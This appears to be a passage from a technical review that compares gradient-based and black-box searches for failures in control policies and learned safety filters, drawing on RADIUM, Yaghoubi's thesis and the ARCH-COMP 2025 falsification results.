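The experiments used twelve environments, none of which has a learned safety filter. Six have no camera: a power grid whose lines can fail, a group of drones that must stay in radio contact in the wind, and a team of robots searching for others that hide, each in two sizes. The other six use simulated camera images: driving on a highway, driving through an intersection, flying a drone among obstacles (two versions), and grasping a box or a mug.

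The other methods compared with RADIUM varied by task. One trained the policy by gradient descent on a fixed set of random conditions, without searching for failures. On the camera tasks, the starting policies had already had similar training and were used in place of this method. Another method alternated gradient descent on the policy with gradient search for the worst conditions. Learning to Collide, a black-box method, used reinforcement learning to find failures. The methods ran on the same model of graphics card with the same total number of samples. Each result is the failure rate or cost of the final policy under 1,000 randomly drawn conditions, averaged over four random seeds.

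Gradients clearly helped in the tasks without cameras. All three methods that used them ended with lower failure rates and costs than Learning to Collide and the gradient-free version of RADIUM. The gradient-based version of RADIUM did best.

With cameras, alternating gradient descent did no better than Learning to Collide. Dawson and colleagues suspect the renderer, because its gradient becomes erratic where one object hides another. Both versions of RADIUM reached low failure rates, and the gradient version was better on some tasks. They credit RADIUM's accept step, which can reject the large jumps that a bad gradient produces. The gradient-free version did surprisingly well given that the policies have between 64,000 and 266,000 parameters, far too many for a random walk to explore thoroughly. Perhaps small changes in many directions were enough to make these policies safer.

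### What the derivatives cost

Dawson and colleagues also timed the rollouts with and without reverse-mode differentiation. The ratios in the last column follow from their timings.

| Task | Inputs to the failure search | Rollout (s) | Rollout with derivatives (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, 14 nodes | 20 | 0.0012 | 0.0017 | 1.4 |
| Power grid, 57 nodes | 80 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 1.3 |
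| Drone formation, 5 drones | 1,280 | 0.033 | 0.054 | 1.7 |
| Drone formation, 10 drones | 1,280 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 1.1 |
| Robot search, small | 100 | 0.0015 | 0.0036 | 2.4 |
| Robot search, large | 200 | 0.0046 | 0.011 | 2.3 |
| Highway, camera | 20 | 0.70 | 1.72 | 2.5 |
| Intersection, camera | 30 | 2.22 | 6.65 | 3.0 |
| Drone, camera, static version | 12 | 0.39 | 1.77 | 4.5 |
| Drone, camera, dynamic version | 12 | 0.39 | 1.83 | 4.7 |
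| Grasping, camera | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.0049 | 1.1 |

Differentiation multiplied the rollout time by 1.1 to 4.7. The ratios for the power grid and robot search are rough, because those timings varied a lot from run to run. (The timing for the small search task is for three seekers and five hiders, although the paper describes that task as six and ten.)

The ratio doesn't depend much on the number of inputs, as expected of reverse-mode differentiation. The wind in the drone formation has 1,280 parameters. Estimating the gradient with respect to them by finite differences, changing one parameter at a time, would take 1,281 rollouts, or more than 13 minutes with ten drones, while the backward pass takes under a second. With the camera drone's 12 inputs, finite differences would take 13 rollouts and about 5 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for the backward pass. The advantage is much smaller here,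 and it disappears if the 13 rollouts can run in parallel.

However, the thousandfold saving is relative to estimating the whole gradient in this way, which no sensible black-box search would do with so many inputs. Dawson and Fan claim "up to 2x fewer iterations" than the random-walk sampler, but they also say each iteration takes two to three times as long, which would cancel or outweigh the saving. With the timings in the table, halving the iterations would save time on the five of eleven rows with a ratio below 2. The search would run about 1.8 times as fast on the ten-drone formation, but would take more than twice as long on the camera drone.

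"Up to" also means that the typical saving was smaller. Dawson and Fan report that the advantage grew with the number of inputs. But in a single sentence, they say both that the two samplers performed similarly on the formation problem and that gradients converged much faster on several tasks, including formation control. This contradiction matters because the formation task has by far the most inputs.

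RADIUM's equal sample budgets favour the gradient version for the same reason. On the camera drone, the gradient version took nearly five times as long as the gradient-free version to draw the same number of samples. With the same time, the gradient-free version could have drawn nearly five times as many samples, which might have erased the small lead that gradients showed on some camera tasks. The lead on tasks without cameras is more likely to remain, at least on the power grid and the formation, where derivatives took little time to compute.

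Writing a differentiable simulator also takes effort that none of the timings include. Dawson and colleagues couldn't use CARLA, so they wrote their own simulator and a basic renderer. They note that simulators with enough fidelity are hard to find, and differentiable ones are even harder to find.

### Repaired policies as evidence of coverage

These experiments mostly measure how good the repaired policy is. A policy might be better because the search found more kinds of failure, or because the method made better use of the failures it had. On the tasks without cameras, the method that used gradients to adjust the policy but never searched for failures beat both gradient-free methods. So at least part of the gradients' advantage in RADIUM probably comes from the repair, which a falsifier doesn't do.

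The test set is also too small to reliably include rare failures. A failure that occurs in one run out of 10,000 has only a 10% chance of appearing among 1,000 random conditions, so finding and fixing it usually wouldn't improve a method's test score.

Dawson and Fan checked coverage more directly in the conference paper that preceded RADIUM. For each method, they compared the final design's costs under the failures that method predicted with its costs under 100,000 random conditions. If the search has covered the failures well, the predicted ones should be about as bad as the worst random ones. On the formation and power-grid tasks, gradient descent's predictions suggested that the repair had removed every failure, but the random conditions still included a long tail of them. Their sampler's predictions matched the worst random cases, both with and without gradients.

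That is the best evidence here about coverage, but it favours sampling over descent, not gradients over black-box search. It also compares only how severe the failures are, so two searches could match the worst costs equally well even if one found a single kind of failure and the other found five.

A small hardware trial suggests that the repairs carry over to a real robot. Dawson and colleagues trained a policy to drive a one-tenth-scale race car past other cars, then repaired it with the gradient version. Under random conditions, the failure rate in simulation fell from 4.4% to 0.6% over 1,000 runs. On the real car, it fell from 25% (5 of 20 runs) to 5% (1 of 20). The drop on hardware could be luck (p = 0.18 by Fisher's exact test), although it agrees with the clear drop in simulation. The original policy failed far more often on the real car than in simulation. No policy repaired without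 gradients was tested on the car, so the trial doesn't compare the two searches.

### Adding gradient steps to a black-box search

Combining gradient-based and black-box search predates RADIUM. In the steam-condenser test by Yaghoubi and Fainekos, random sampling and simulated annealing failed every time until the search also took gradient steps. *Optimization Based Verification and Synthesis for Safe Autonomy* (Yaghoubi, 2021) gives the details needed to judge how fair that comparison was.

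Each attempt had a 60-second limit. The combined search began a gradient descent whenever random sampling failed to improve 50 times in a row, or annealing 30 times. It found a violation after about 16 seconds on average with random sampling and 13 with annealing. Dividing these times by the number of simulations gives about 0.2 seconds per simulation, compared with 0.1 for the searches without gradients. Using gradients roughly doubled the time per simulation, but the combined search still found violations much faster than the searches without them.

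The gradient search could also change the input by any amount at any moment, while the searches without gradients could only choose inputs made of 12 constant pieces. Some of the violations may have been impossible to produce with such inputs. If so, the searches without gradients had a harder task, and the gradient contributed less than the result suggests.

Two further tests in Yaghoubi's thesis avoid this problem by giving both searches the same inputs and 100 samples per attempt. The first had 22 inputs and searched for a way to push an engine's air–fuel ratio out of its allowed range. Annealing alone found no violation in 50 attempts, while annealing with gradient steps found one in 11 of the 50. The second had 40 inputs and searched for a way to steer a vehicle with two thrusters past two obstacles to a goal, which is the same problem as falsifying the claim that no successful run exists.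 Annealing alone succeeded in 6 of 40 attempts, and adding gradients raised this to 24. Neither result includes the time spent computing gradients. The forward method used to compute them takes longer as the number of inputs grows, so the saving in time was probably smaller than the saving in samples.

### The 2025 falsification competition

The competition that supplied the chasing-cars benchmark also compares black-box methods with each other. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives that year's results. Seven tools took part, again with ten attempts at each requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. Each team used its own computers, so the tools are compared by number of simulations, not by time. None of the tools used gradients from the system under test.

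The table shows four results for a car with an automatic gearbox, where the search controls the throttle and brake. Each entry gives the number of successful attempts out of ten and the mean number of simulations those attempts needed. ForeSee uses CMA-ES, Ψ-TaLiRo used Bayesian optimisation, and FReaK is the surrogate method that solves an integer program.

| Requirement | Random | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo | FReaK |
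|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 s | 10, 7.6 | 7, 136 | 10, 9.7 | 10, 2.1 |
| Car's speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 5, 406 | 0 | 10, 4.8 |
| Fourth gear, once engaged, stays engaged for 2.5 s | 3, 932 | 10, 61 | 6, 1,008 | 10, 2.4 |
| The same, with inputs that change at most every 5 s | 10, 48 | 10, 61 | 10, 37 | 10, 103 |

Where failures are common, as in the top row, random sampling does about as well as anything and the cleverer methods can do worse. Where they are rare, it often fails. (Ψ-TaLiRo had a handicap, since its team gave it 1,500 simulations for all the requirements on a model together instead of 1,500 for each.)

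The bottom two rows concern the same requirement and differ only in how freely the input can vary. Restricting the input raised random sampling's successes from 3 to 10 and cut its mean from 932 simulations to 48, but raised FReaK's mean from 2.4 simulations to 103. ForeSee used piecewise-constant inputs in both cases, so its result is the same. The input shape can so matter more than the search method, and a comparison that allows a different shape for each method partly measures the effect of the shape.

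The steam condenser is also among the competition's problems. When the tools could shape the input freely, FReaK found a violation in all ten attempts, after 45 simulations on average, and no other tool found any. When the input had to consist of 20 constant pieces, every tool with a reported result failed. These results make it more likely that the shape of the input contributed to the gradient search's success in the earlier test. FReaK's average also shows that a good surrogate can match gradients on this problem, since the gradient searches needed 62 and 87 simulations.

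Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner because the tools need different amounts of tuning and some teams didn't attempt every problem. One team wrote extra objectives by hand after studying how each model works, which helps a search but takes an engineer's time.

### When each method should win

Whether random sampling is enough depends on how rare the failures are. In the test by Givens and colleagues, where one aircraft tried to hit another, most learned filters let through collisions in 2% to 17% of runs. At those rates, random starts produce a collision within about 50 runs on average, which is enough to show that the filter is faulty. ConDR, the best filter, had no collisions in at least 1,200 runs of the easiest setting, so its true rate there is probably below 0.25%. Guided search becomes more useful as filters reach that level, or once the tester has fixed the common failures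 and wants to find the rare ones.

Whether the guided search needs gradients depends on the **dimension**, or number of inputs. With one input, as in the corridor, a black-box search can try a slightly stronger wind and a slightly weaker one and see which brings the drone closer to a wall. With many inputs, nearly every random change is close to perpendicular to the gradient. For steps small enough that the margin changes in proportion to them, the best of 10 random steps with 4 inputs typically lowers the margin by about three quarters as much as a gradient step of the same length. With 1,280 inputs, the best of 1,000 random steps typically lowers it by only about 9% as much.

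A tester can sometimes avoid the problem by using fewer inputs. If the worst disturbance only switches between its limits, a handful of switching times may describe it as well as 500 separate values, and a black-box search over those times could be enough. But some failures may occur only under disturbances that the shorter description can't express.

A gradient search needs smoothness to use its advantage. Contact, switching and masked gradients can each leave it with a useless or wrong search direction. A black-box search can also get stuck on a plateau, where small steps all return the same margin, but it can take larger steps. In the earlier sensor example, a step of more than 5 cm is enough to leave the plateau.

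**Parallel hardware** favours black-box search, and random sampling most of all. Suppose a GPU simulates 10,000 runs at once, and a gradient search needs 30 sequential steps that each take three times as long as a simulation. The gradient search then takes as long as 90 batches of simulations. If one run in 100,000 fails, random sampling needs only about 10 batches on average and finishes first. If one in ten million fails, it needs about 1,000 batches, and the gradient search finishes much sooner. Running many gradient searches at once improves coverage but doesn't make any of them finish sooner. Bayesian optimisation gains the least, because its basic form chooses each run only after the previous one has finished.

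A reasonable approach is therefore to start with a large random batch, which gives a rough estimate of how common failures are, and then apply gradient steps to the runs that came closest to failing. The random batch takes little compute, and its near misses are more varied than the end points of a search from a single starting point.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared the whole gradient method, including backpropagation through a learned safety filter to the disturbances, with black-box search on the same filter. The comparisons above involve either gradients through systems without such a filter or black-box search on other kinds of systems.

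The closest test on safety filters is *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which attacked hand-designed filters for humanoid robots without using gradients. Across 35 vulnerable scenarios, the cross-entropy method found 1.86 times as many failures as random search, although the abstract gives the ratio as three.

The two-aircraft problem would be a good first test, because a grid solver can compute its true safe set, and any collision that starts inside that set is a failure of the filter. But the problem has only three or six state variables and a simple pursuer, so black-box search may do as well as gradients. A convincing result would also need a second system with hundreds of disturbance inputs, such as a quadrotor with a separate gust at every time step.

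On both systems, each search should have the same limits, input shape, GPU and running time, with enough seeds to distinguish a real difference from chance. The tester would record the time to the first failure and the number of distinct failures at the end. Running the gradient search with both the filter's exact derivatives and relaxed ones would also help. If gradient search does worse than black-box search, the cause could be masked gradients in the filter, which might be fixable.
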